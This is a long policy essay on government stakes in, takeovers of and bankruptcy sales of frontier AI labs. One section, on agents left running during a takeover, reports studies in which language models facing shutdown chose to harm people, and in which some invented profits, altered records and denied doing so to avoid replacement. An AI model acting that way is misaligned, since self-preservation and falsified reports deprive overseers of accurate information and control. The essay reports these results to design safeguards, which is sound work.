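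At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion but would provide little control. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the government has no seat on Intel's board, despite holding a larger stake in that company. Lichtenberg called a stake in companies that lose billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That description fits buying new shares, because the public money goes to the company, but not receiving a 5% stake for free, though the company might expect favours in return.

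### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders' bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), would tax AI companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. They would pay the tax in newly issued shares, and the Treasury would have to hold 50% of all the company's shares immediately after payment. A company in which the Treasury previously held no shares would therefore have to issue as many new shares as it already had.

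If a company has 100 shares and issues *n* more to the Treasury, the Treasury owns *n* / (100 + *n*) of the company.

| New shares for the Treasury | Total shares | Treasury's stake | Stake of a founder with 10 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 250 | 60% | 4% |

The bill therefore requires 100 new shares; 50 would give the Treasury only a third of the total. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* calculates the same number. The penalty for underpaying replaces 50% with 60% in the calculation, and the last row shows its apparent aim.

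The new shares must match each class of existing ones, so the Treasury would get half of any class with extra votes. The founders' share of Anthropic's votes would fall from 50.1% to about 25%. The Treasury would probably also hold half of any special class of shares that elects directors, which could leave it deadlocked with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes the tax as a one-time transfer, but the bill also taxes shares that a company issues later, including those it gives to employees. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion, already half owned by the Treasury, sold $10 billion of new shares to investors. The lab would then be worth $110 billion. The Treasury would receive enough free shares to keep its half, so its stake would rise from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors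 would own $10 billion, and the older private shareholders' stake would fall from $50 billion to $45 billion. In effect, half of the money raised would go to the state. Labs would have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares, and more debt would make them more likely to fail.

The bill would also force AI companies to separate from other businesses within 90 days, so Google, for instance, could not keep its AI operations in the same group as its other businesses. A seven-member commission within the Treasury would manage the shares and choose directors, who would promote goals such as public safety and workers' welfare, even at the expense of profit. The fund could pay for public benefits, but the bill forbids using it to rescue an insolvent company.

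A half stake in the example lab would be worth nothing in a sale, because the lab's creditors would receive all the proceeds. The Treasury would have votes and board seats until the lab went bankrupt, but no money from the fund to save it. S. 4825 is mainly a way to share the profits of successful labs, and Congress would need to pass a separate law to deal with a failing one.

The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill in court. They could argue that taking half a company is a taking of property, whatever Congress calls it. They could also argue that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Supporters would reply that it is a tax on doing business in AI and that the government doesn't have to compensate anyone for a tax. The supporters' argument would have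 to justify very large uncompensated losses, since Anthropic's shareholders alone could lose about $1 trillion.

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, objects to both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. Thierer argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, while competition is better at finding out what works. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulations. American Action Forum adds that labs could use their government directors to obtain contracts or keep out new competitors. The bill bans the commission from coordinating rival companies, but directors with the same goals at every lab might vote alike without explicitly coordinating.

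These are good objections to taking half of a profitable industry, but they are weaker when a single lab is about to collapse. The realistic alternatives may then be a takeover by its largest rival or a sudden closure, and neither helps competition much.

### Buying a lab that investors have rejected

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that frontier labs might never make lasting profits. The labs' models are expensive to train and become outdated within months, and open models a few months behind are available for free. But the labs' staff and products could still be valuable to the public, so Schneier and Sanders propose public ownership if the markets reject the companies.

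One proposal would divide each lab in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. The computing side would operate like a public water or electricity company, with local or regional ownership and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil service salaries. The public labs could share training runs instead of competing to build ever larger models.

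A bankruptcy sale would make the purchase affordable. The government could offer $22 billion for the example lab as a working business. If nobody else bid, the government might pay only a little more than the $12 billion that creditors would get from a break-up. Running the lab would cost much more over time, because at its present rate of spending it would need $18 billion of public money a year on top of what customers paid.

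The pay proposal is the weakest part. Schneier and Sanders say that staff who dislike civil service pay can leave, which is fine if the whole industry has collapsed. If only one lab has failed, its researchers could join a rival within days, so the government would have to offer retention pay at first and reduce salaries later.

Anthropic held a record share sale three months after the essay appeared, so the market has not rejected it so far. Several readers of the essay on Schneier's website also objected that private buyers would buy what was left of a failed lab. That may be true of the example lab, but a public owner would have less reason than a private buyer to make money from the unsafe model. A government might still be tempted to give the model to its intelligence agencies, so the law authorising the purchase should specify what happens to models that the lab had withheld.

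### Getting out again

A government rescue can last for many years, though governments usually describe rescues as temporary. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders and turn them into securities. Their regulator took control as conservator in September 2008, when falling house prices threatened to bankrupt them. The Treasury promised them money in return for senior preferred shares, which rank ahead of other shares, and the right to buy 79.9% of their ordinary shares. Neither the law nor the agreements set a date for ending the conservatorship, and it continues 18 years later.

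In 2012 the government changed the terms so that almost all of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's profits went to the Treasury. Shareholders sued, and in July 2026 an appeals court upheld an award of about $812 million, including interest (Asianet Newsable, *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*). The investor Michael Burry estimates that the Treasury's claim on the companies has grown to around $388 billion. He is concerned that converting this claim into ordinary shares would reduce other shareholders' ownership by at least 90% (Financial Express, *Michael Burry shifts Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac bets*, 2026).

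Trump wanted to return Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to private ownership, but on 20 October 2026 his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, put the question off to "the next year, the year after", according to *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026). Bessent's priority is to avoid raising the cost of mortgages. Two weeks later, the companies' shares fell more than 20% after the Democrats won Congress, Reuters reported in *Fannie Mae et Freddie Mac s'effondrent*. By mid-November the push to privatise them had failed, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026). Homebuyers have long benefited from the government's backing, and any politician who removes it risks being blamed for higher mortgage rates.

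Uniper, Germany's largest gas importer, nearly collapsed in 2022 when Russia's Gazprom stopped delivering gas and it had to buy replacements at much higher prices. The German government first bought €8 billion of new shares at €1.70 each, according to Enerdata's *The EU Commission approves Germany’s €34.5bn plan to nationalise Uniper*. This added about 4.7 billion shares to the roughly 370 million that already existed. The government also bought out the main shareholder and put in more money later. It now owns 99.12% of Uniper and has a deadline for its exit.

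The European Commission had to approve the rescue of Uniper because EU law restricts state aid. As a condition, Germany promised to reduce its stake to no more than 25% plus one share by the end of 2028. If Germany misses the deadline, it must submit a restructuring plan to the Commission, according to NS Energy. Uniper also faced limits on buying other companies until the end of 2026, which made it harder to use state money to expand at its competitors' expense.

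The deadline seems to be prompting a sale. *RWE-Interesse an Uniper* (trend.at, 2026) reports that the finance ministry plans to sell up to 74.12% of the company. In November 2026 the Norwegian energy company Equinor and a group led by the investment firm Brookfield were among those invited to make binding offers, according to Steitz's *Brookfield, CPPIB consortium enters next round in Uniper sales process, sources say*. The government could instead sell shares on the stock market. A deal could value Uniper at up to €14 billion. At that price, the state's whole stake would be worth about €13.9 billion, slightly more than the €13.5 billion bailout.

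A fixed sale date can weaken the seller's position because bidders know time is running out. Germany has some protection, since missing its deadline would lead to a new plan rather than an automatic sale. It will also keep enough shares to block major decisions. The United States has no outside body like the Commission, so Congress would have to write a deadline of perhaps three years into the statute authorising a lab's purchase, and require a new vote to extend it. The government should be able to miss the deadline if no buyer could protect the weights, but it should have to explain the delay publicly. It could keep a golden share after the sale to stop the new owner from moving the technology abroad.

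### Owning a lab and regulating it

A government that owns part of a lab profits when the lab does well, and strict safety rules may reduce those profits. If the Treasury held a half stake in Anthropic worth about $1 trillion, a safety order that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the public $100 billion on paper. The government could also favour the companies it owns over their rivals. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted by CBS News, compares it to a referee with a stake in the teams.

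S. 4825 is meant to reduce the first conflict by letting its directors put public safety ahead of profit. But the bill also allows annual spending of up to 5% of the fund's value, provided this does not require the fund to sell shares. Labs that are still investing heavily pay no dividends, so at first there might be no money to spend. For a $1 trillion holding, the 5% limit is $50 billion a year, or about $150 per American. Once people expected those payments, the commission would face pressure to make labs pay dividends, possibly out of money they would otherwise spend on safety.

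Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends keeping any public stake passive. A separate fund would own the stake, with few or no voting rights, and the lab's regulator and government customers would have no role in the fund. The lab would still have to obey competition and liability law and would have no right to a rescue. In return for public support, it could promise to maintain critical public services and place safety records in escrow. These safeguards make sense for a small stake in a healthy lab, but they would not work for a lab the government had taken over to prevent a disaster, because someone would have to decide what to do with its models.

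Nuclear power offers some evidence about how to separate regulation from promotion and ownership. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it neglected safety. Japan made a similar change after Fukushima. In 2021 its new, independent regulator barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failings, and it kept the ban in place until the end of 2023. It did so even though the state controlled most of TEPCO's votes and needed the plant's income to help recover the cost of the accident.

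The Japanese case suggests that state ownership need not weaken regulation if a different body has the legal power to stop the company and uses it. But one case cannot show that independence always works, and Japan's regulator had unusually strong public support after a nuclear disaster. For an AI lab, the regulator would need its own engineers, access to every model the lab had trained and a budget that did not depend on the lab's profits. Like an agency that issues emergency orders, it should be separate from the lab's government customers, and it should not answer to the minister who manages the shares. Only Congress or a court should be able to overturn its decisions.

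## Keeping the technology and the staff secure after a takeover

A court order or a purchase of shares can give someone legal control of an AI lab immediately, but the lab's engineers will still hold the passwords and its models will still be running on other companies' computers. The new administrator, whether a receiver, an insolvency practitioner or a government appointee, has to turn legal control into practical control within hours. Nobody appears to have done this at a frontier lab, so the nearest evidence comes from failed banks, computer security, the staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 and the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026.

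### The first days

The work starts with the data centres. A lab may rent computers from several companies in several countries, and each owner needs a document that proves whose instructions to follow. A foreign owner might ignore an American court, much as Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary stopped taking instructions from the Netherlands. If an owner refuses to cooperate, the administrator should disconnect that site from the lab's other systems and treat any weights stored there as outside the administrator's control.

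Next, the administrator changes who can reach the model's weights. The new key holders should log in successfully before the old ones lose access, or there might be nobody able to fix a fault during the handover. Most engineers can keep the access they need for their jobs, but the administrator should deal first with the few people who can copy a whole model, because copying is quick. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Limiting a site's outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second would stretch this to about 44 hours. Customers of a text model might hardly notice the limit, since text takes up little space.

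The administrator's team then counts the copies of the weights and compares them with the inventory in the resolution plan. It should also search the records for large transfers in the previous weeks, in case someone expected the takeover. At this point, the team should stop any training run that builds on a dangerous model, saving its progress first so that they can restart it if the pause was a mistake.

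The usual engineers should keep running the services that people rely on. For the first week, the administrator should allow only urgent software updates, because updates cause many outages. Staff need to hear within the hour who is in charge, whether their pay will arrive and how long their jobs are likely to last. Customers need to know which services will continue, and until when. The example lab's administrator could promise three months of service, provided the reserve lasts that long.

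### Why staff matter more than in a steel mill

In the 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of such a lab, argues that frontier labs, unlike steel mills, have no fixed recipe that a new owner could keep using. Training runs succeed or fail for reasons that the researchers often can't explain, and much of what they learn stays in their heads. The researchers are also hard to keep, because California doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, and many of the best are already rich enough to ignore a bonus for staying.

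A government can replace a lab's chief executive but can't make its researchers work hard for the new one. In the essay's invented scenario, a lab retrains a model under government orders, and the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key people then leave within a month, and each departure forces a reorganisation that slows everyone else.

This argument is strongest for a government that wants the lab to keep producing the best models in the world. An administrator who only has to arrange a sale within three months mostly needs the people who run the servers, guard the weights and maintain the safety filters. Star researchers matter to the administrator mainly because a buyer will pay less for the lab without them.

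The staff's bargaining power may also be shrinking. jhallard expects control to pass to a few executives as labs automate their research. A lab that depends on 15 executives is easier to coerce than one that depends on 200 researchers. This change may be well under way at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, although writing code is a different job from deciding which experiment to try next.

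### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped to dismiss Altman. The head of the software company Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and some of OpenAI's customers approached rival labs. Altman returned to the company within five days of his dismissal.

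Testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI helps to explain why the threat worked. By the morning after the dismissal, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to employ the staff and take on their OpenAI shares. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reports that one co-founder estimated the cost at about $25 billion, which is roughly $32 million per employee. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, said that Microsoft's offer made the threat much more credible, California Insider reported. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

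Nobody knows how many of the 747 employees who signed the letter would have left, since signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. They were also defending a popular chief executive whose dismissal the board had barely explained, and they might have reacted differently to an insolvency. In one respect, though, a rival could hire staff away from a failing lab more easily. Microsoft was preparing to match employees' shares worth billions of dollars, but shares in the example lab would be worthless, so a rival would not need to match them.

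### Keeping people who are free to leave

The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and American courts won't order employees to keep working for an employer. An administrator therefore has to persuade staff to stay, most obviously by offering them more money. When the FDIC took over Silicon Valley Bank, it offered employees 45 days' work at one and a half times their normal pay. It found a buyer for the bank in just over two weeks, though many employees might have stayed that long without the extra pay.

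Suppose the example lab promised $2 million to each of 300 essential people if they stayed until the sale. This would cost $600 million, or 3 cents per dollar of unsecured debt. Creditors would still gain if the payments prevented a drop of more than about 3% in the sale price. The lab would need to add this money to its reserve, bringing it to $5.1 billion, and would therefore have to hand over control slightly earlier. It should also agree the terms in advance, because a bankruptcy court can approve retention pay for directors and senior executives only under strict conditions, including that the person has a genuine job offer elsewhere at the same pay or more.

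Another option is secondment, in which one employer lends staff to another. A cloud company's engineers could help run the servers, but they would need time to learn the lab's systems, and a competitor's engineers might learn the lab's secrets. Secondment might work better for bringing back the lab's former staff. If a rival hired one of the lab's safety engineers, the administrator could pay the rival to lend that person back until the sale.

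If too few staff can be persuaded to stay, a rule like one used in nuclear regulation could be a fallback. American reactors must have a minimum number of licensed operators on every shift, so an owner who lost too many could not lawfully keep a reactor running. An AI law could set a similar minimum for the people who maintain a model's safety filters. If staffing fell below that minimum, the administrator would have to restrict the model or switch it off, even if customers were still paying for it.

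Officials can also lock out employees they need. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A takeover order with the same wording could remove some of a lab's best engineers on the first day. The order should instead name essential foreign employees and let them keep working under supervision while officials vet them.

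### When the computers belong to someone else

A lab's bill from a single supplier can be very large. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to a prospectus cited in News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). That is nearly as much as the example lab spends on everything. SpaceX also owns a competing lab, xAI, so it could use the computers itself if Anthropic stopped paying.

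Microsoft has faced this choice with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could not build two supercomputers, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported. Microsoft also gave OpenAI steep discounts, according to *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'* in The Indian Express. A supplier might not do as much for an administrator as it did for a partner. If the example lab paid $1 billion a month for computing after a 20% discount, losing the discount would cost it another $250 million a month.

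If a supplier switched off the computers, the lab's services would stop at once and its customers would start to leave. The weights would remain on the supplier's disks, out of the administrator's reach. In bankruptcy, a supplier with a continuing contract generally has to keep performing it while the lab pays for new service, and the automatic stay prevents the supplier from cutting the lab off to collect old debts. But the lab must eventually pay those debts if it wants to keep the contract or pass it to a buyer. A solvent lab that the government took over for safety reasons would have no stay and would depend on the terms of its contracts.

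The administrator should therefore separate old bills from new ones. If the example lab owed its cloud company $3 billion, paying that debt immediately would use up two-thirds of the reserve, but it could wait until the sale. Paying for each new week of service in advance would take about $230 million at a time and remove the supplier's best reason to stop service.

### Withdrawing a model that others have built on

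An administrator may find that a model already on sale is too dangerous to leave running. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes several possible responses, including blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing some of its abilities, banning certain uses and shutting it down. It recommends agreeing these measures with customers beforehand and preparing fallbacks, such as an older model or human staff. Hospitals and other safety-critical customers could go on a list of users who keep their access when everyone else loses it.

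Attackers could get around a list of approved customers by breaking into those customers' accounts. In one of the framework's scenarios, a company facing a wave of attacks on its model considers sparing its approved customers but decides against it for this reason.

O'Brien and colleagues also expected withdrawal to become harder as more businesses came to depend on each model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them. The government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, also just three days after its release, but Anthropic said it had already deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

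The company had about 90 minutes to comply and cut off every user, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. Executives in India described the loss of access as an operational shock that came without warning. Some of them sell technology services and none put a figure on the damage, so their accounts are better evidence that the shutdown surprised customers than of how much damage it did. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which probably spared many customers more serious disruption.

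Restoring the model took longer than removing it. Mythos 5 returned to some American organisations after the government approved this on 26 June, and most users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, but customers who used it through other companies' clouds waited longer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocked the reported trick more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. An administrator should expect that the restored model will no longer do what some customers' software relies on it to do.

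For the example lab, a 19-day withdrawal of a model that brings in $400 million a month would cost about $250 million. If a quarter of the customers never came back, the lab would then lose $100 million a month.

### Agents left running during a takeover

An administrator also inherits the lab's AI agents, some of which may be able to change the lab's code or read staff messages. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave when they are at risk of being shut down. They combined 20 fields of work, 10 roles and five crises to produce 1,000 written scenarios. One of the crises was the bankruptcy of the organisation hosting the model. In each scenario, the model could act ethically and probably be shut down, or save itself by harming people.

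The researchers asked 20 models for two answers to each scenario, one to show users and an "inner" one that supposedly nobody else would see. The table shows results for six models across all five crises.

| Model | Harmful choice in the answer for users | Harmful choice in the "inner" answer | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
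| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.9% | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

The high figures in the third column probably result more from the question than from the models. Asking for secret thoughts that contrast with public ones encourages a model to write a villainous character. When the researchers asked three small models for a single choice instead, the harmful share was much lower. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 4.1%, compared with 45.9% in its "inner" answers. The scenarios were also artificial. Another language model wrote them so that the ethical choice threatened the agent's survival and the harmful one would be hard to detect. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

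A smaller experiment is more worrying because the models took actions instead of picking an option. Four models each managed a company's accounts five times, after reading that repeated losses would lead the board to replace them and that nobody monitored changes to the raw data. All reported the two profitable years correctly. By the third year of losses, three of the models each invented a profit in four of their five runs, and the fourth did so in two. They often also altered the underlying records, and three of the four denied it when asked.

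Five runs per model are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and the instructions practically pointed out the opportunity to cheat. But a takeover could easily create the same conditions. Agents might read about the lab's possible closure in staff emails while the people who normally check their work were busy or had left. If the lab had 10,000 agents running and only one in a thousand behaved this way, the administrator would have ten cases to find.

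The safest response is to limit what AI agents can do, whatever their motives. Before the announcement, the administrator should remove the agents' access to weights, passwords and payments, and send records of their actions to a system they cannot change. People should check financial figures against bank statements instead of asking an agent whether it altered them. The administrator should also word the agents' instructions carefully and tell them that stopping safely is an acceptable result. Adding a few lines to one small model's instructions about the importance of its mission and the finality of shutdown raised its rate of harmful choices from 8.2% to 46.4%.

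### A checklist for the example lab

Some of these steps are much less useful once news of the takeover is out. A few trusted engineers will have to know in advance, and the administrator should keep that group small and record who is in it.

| Step | Before the takeover is public? |
|---|---|
| Prepare proof of authority for every data centre owner | Yes |
| Test the new key holders' access at every site | Yes |
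| Limit outgoing traffic and lock the unreleased model | Yes |
| Replace the old key holders and restrict the agents | Yes, in the last few minutes |
| Pay for the first week of computing, about $230 million | Yes |
| Set aside $600 million and prepare 300 retention offers | Yes, but send them with the announcement |
| Tell staff, then customers | No, both on the first day |
| Pause training runs that build on the unreleased model | No, within the first day |
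| Count every copy of the weights and check recent transfers | Start from the records beforehand; finish within 44 hours |
| Agree how to handle the cloud company's old bills | No, within the first week |

If the news leaks early, the administrator should limit outgoing traffic and lock the unreleased model immediately, even if the new key holders have not finished their tests. A few hours of disrupted service would do less damage than a stolen copy, which nobody could get back.

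## Selling or transferring what the company owned

Once an administrator has secured a failed company, it needs a new owner. In an American bankruptcy, ownership usually changes through a sale under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company or its trustee sell property with a judge's approval. This is quicker than a full Chapter 11 plan because creditors don't vote on the sale.

### How a section 363 sale works

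The company normally starts by finding an opening bidder, known as a stalking horse, who signs a contract to buy the assets at a price that becomes the minimum for the auction. If another bidder wins, the opening bidder usually receives a fee, often up to about 3% of its bid. On a $22 billion opening bid for the example lab, a 3% fee would be $660 million, so creditors would gain only if a competing offer beat the opening bid by more than that.

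The judge then decides whether to approve the winning bidder. Judges generally defer to the company's business judgement, though they examine a sale of nearly everything it owns more closely. An approval order takes effect after 14 days unless the judge shortens the wait. Once the sale closes, an appeal generally can't undo it if the buyer acted in good faith and no court had put the sale on hold. An official who objects to the buyer therefore has about two weeks after the order to persuade a court to put the sale on hold.

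The buyer usually takes the assets "free and clear" of old claims, so lenders with a claim over the assets have a claim on the sale money instead. Jimerson Birr's *Free and Clear Does Not Mean Free of Every Obligation* (2026) lists some of the conditions that allow this, such as the claim holder's consent or a genuine dispute over the claim. The buyer of a database may still have to respect privacy policies, contracts and regulations that limit its use. Similarly, the buyer of an AI lab would not take on the lab's unpaid bills but would still have to obey the law. Promises in the lab's safety policy might not bind the buyer unless the sale contract repeated them.

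### Why the highest bidder may be the wrong owner

An auction can favour the least careful buyer, because spending on safety reduces what a buyer can pay and the people whom the technology might harm are not bidding. Suppose the example lab's unreleased model would earn its next owner $2 billion. A bidder with no interest in safety could pay up to $2 billion for it. One that planned to spend $800 million on safeguards could pay only $1.2 billion, and one that planned to lock the model away would pay nothing.

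A trustee can choose the "highest or otherwise best" offer, so a lower bid can win if it is more likely to go through. This gives creditors some reason to avoid a buyer that regulators might reject. Suppose the top bidder offered $24 billion for the whole lab, including the unreleased model, and regulators blocked the deal after three months. A second three-month sale, for $22 billion without the model, would use up the lab's remaining cash.

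| | Paid per dollar of unsecured debt |
|---|---|
| The $24bn sale goes through | 92.5 cents |
| The lab sells for $22bn at the first attempt, without the model | 82.5 cents |
| Regulators block the $24bn sale, and the lab then sells for $22bn | 60 cents |

On these figures, the higher bid is a bad gamble for creditors if the chance of rejection is more than about 31%. But a backup bidder who could buy immediately would remove most of that risk, so creditors would have much less reason to be careful.

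### What an AI company can sell

A lab's main assets are its weights, data, code and contracts. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that the law usually protects weights only as trade secrets, and only if the company takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A struggling lab that dismissed its security staff could therefore weaken its legal claim to the weights, its most valuable asset, and make them easier to steal.

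A bankrupt company can usually keep or transfer a contract even if the contract forbids a transfer. The exception is when another law lets the other party refuse to deal with a new company, and courts have applied this to non-exclusive patent and copyright licences. Courts disagree about whether the bankrupt company can keep such a licence. According to Morgan Lewis, appeals courts in four regions generally say it can't without the other party's consent if the law would prevent a transfer. Two others allow it if the company doesn't plan to transfer the licence.

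That disagreement could decide whether a lab can reorganise, but a lab that sells its assets would need the licensor's consent under either approach. If the licensor of essential data demanded $1 billion for its consent, the example lab's unsecured creditors would lose 5 cents on the dollar.

Other AI companies have less to sell. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that adapt somebody else's model and companies that only pay for access to one. Those that only pay for access may have little to offer a buyer beyond a contract they cannot transfer. The paper deliberately leaves out companies that develop and supply their own models, as frontier labs do.

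A buyer may find that a company has little of the AI it advertised. The start-up Builder.ai, for example, promised to build apps with AI. Its parent company entered Chapter 7 bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025, and an article that August questioned whether human programmers had done work that the company attributed to AI. Chafetz and colleagues conclude that lawyers should bring in technical experts early to check that the AI exists, works and belongs to the company. At the example lab, bidders would also want to test the unreleased model, which they could do by sending it questions over a monitored connection, without receiving a copy.

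### 23andMe and the sale of genetic data

23andMe sold DNA tests and held genetic data on about 13 million customers. In 2023 hackers obtained personal data about roughly 7 million people, and the resulting legal claims helped push the company into Chapter 11 bankruptcy in March 2025. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, seven bidders took part in an auction that opened at $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won with $256 million. The backup bidder was TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit just created by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive. TTAM then raised its offer to $305 million, the judge allowed another round, and Regeneron did not bid again.

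More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the 23andMe sale, mainly over privacy. Under U.S. bankruptcy law (*11 U.S.C. § 363*), a company can sell personal data in violation of its own privacy policy only after a privacy ombudsman is appointed and the court approves the sale. It was unclear whether 23andMe needed an ombudsman, but the parties agreed to have one. The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, reported about six weeks after the judge ordered the appointment. He could not say with certainty that the sale was consistent with the company's privacy promises, or rule out that it would break state laws. His main recommendation was to ask every customer for consent before transferring their data.

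Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on 27 June without requiring this. Five states still argued that their laws required each customer's consent before a testing company transferred genetic data. 23andMe avoided the objection by moving the data into a new subsidiary and selling that to TTAM. Walsh held that moving the data within the company did not require consent, and that the laws did not restrict who owned a testing company. If the states had won, 23andMe could still have issued new shares to TTAM through a Chapter 11 plan without customers' consent, though this would have cost perhaps $20 million more.

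TTAM agreed to conditions requiring it to keep the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data, withhold personal information from insurers, accept limits on future sales and pay for two years of identity-theft monitoring. Walsh refused to add a general duty to act in customers' best interests, because nobody had the job of interpreting or enforcing it.

California tried and failed in three courts to halt the sale of 23andMe, and the deal closed (White and Williams, *23andMe Sale Update*). The state dropped its appeal in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale*, 2025). In July 2026, Walsh barred California from seeking money from the old company over the data breach, though the state could still pursue other remedies (Insurance Journal, *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach*, 2026).

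The result was partly luck, because the highest bidder was also the one that planned to change the least for customers. If Regeneron had bid $306 million, the court might have had to choose between price and privacy. Customers could also protect themselves by deleting their accounts, as about 1.9 million did during the case, whereas nobody can opt out of the risk from a dangerous AI model.

### Iridium and Ultra Safe Nuclear

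Iridium's satellite telephone network cost about $5 billion, and the company went bankrupt in August 1999, months after the network's launch. Motorola, which operated the satellites, proposed to bring them all down unless it received a suitable offer, according to the Clinton Presidential Library. Motorola spent months preparing to bring them down in a controlled way over 14 months. Good Morning America's *Pentagon Moves to Keep Iridium Satellites Aloft* (2000) reported that the Pentagon feared "widespread anxiety" about falling satellites. The Pentagon also wanted to keep using the network, which was the only one in low orbit that covered the whole world.

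In December 2000 the Department of Defense agreed to pay Iridium $72 million for two years of unlimited airtime for 20,000 government users, with options that could bring the total to $252 million. This allowed investors led by Dan Colussy, a former airline president, to buy the business for $25 million, 0.5% of what its satellite network had cost. They hired Boeing to operate the satellites. Iridium is still in business and had revenue of $872 million in 2025.

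The government saved Iridium by buying its service, without owning the company. It could use the same method to help a careful bidder buy an AI lab. If safeguards reduced the bidder's offer by $800 million, a government contract that earned the bidder $800 million in profit could make up the difference. This would work only if the government had a real use for the service.

Ultra Safe Nuclear, an American company that developed small reactors and nuclear fuel, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2024. Standard Nuclear, a new company, opened the bidding at $28 million and acquired the fuel business. NANO Nuclear Energy bought the microreactor designs for $8.5 million. Ultra Safe Nuclear had never built a reactor, so NANO Nuclear still needed permits to run one. Even an existing federal nuclear licence can pass to a new owner only with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent.

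### Screening the buyers

No regulator has a similar veto over the buyer of an AI lab, though other laws would rule out some bidders. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, including purchases in bankruptcy, and the president can block them. A full review can take 105 days, during which the example lab would spend about $5.2 billion, more than its $4.5 billion reserve. A foreign bidder would therefore need to apply well before the auction ended. The committee has no power over a purely American buyer.

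Export controls can stop a buyer from sending technology abroad, and may also stop foreign engineers from inspecting it during an auction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Neither export controls nor foreign-investment review would prevent a reckless American company from buying an unreleased model and using it in the United States.

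A licensing law could cover every buyer, and the 23andMe ruling suggests it would still apply in bankruptcy. 23andMe had argued that its privacy policy allowed the sale and that state laws therefore could not restrict it. Judge Walsh disagreed, noting that bankrupt companies must generally obey laws that restrict the sale of, for example, firearms, controlled drugs and human organs. A law against selling dangerous models to unapproved buyers should therefore bind a bankruptcy trustee too, although other courts need not follow Walsh's reasoning.

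Congress would need to make such a law apply to all owners, solvent or not, because the Bankruptcy Code overrides laws that take property away from a company just because it is insolvent. The law should also cover sales of the company itself. Otherwise a lab could copy 23andMe by putting the model in a subsidiary and selling the subsidiary.

### Wu's argument about defence contractors

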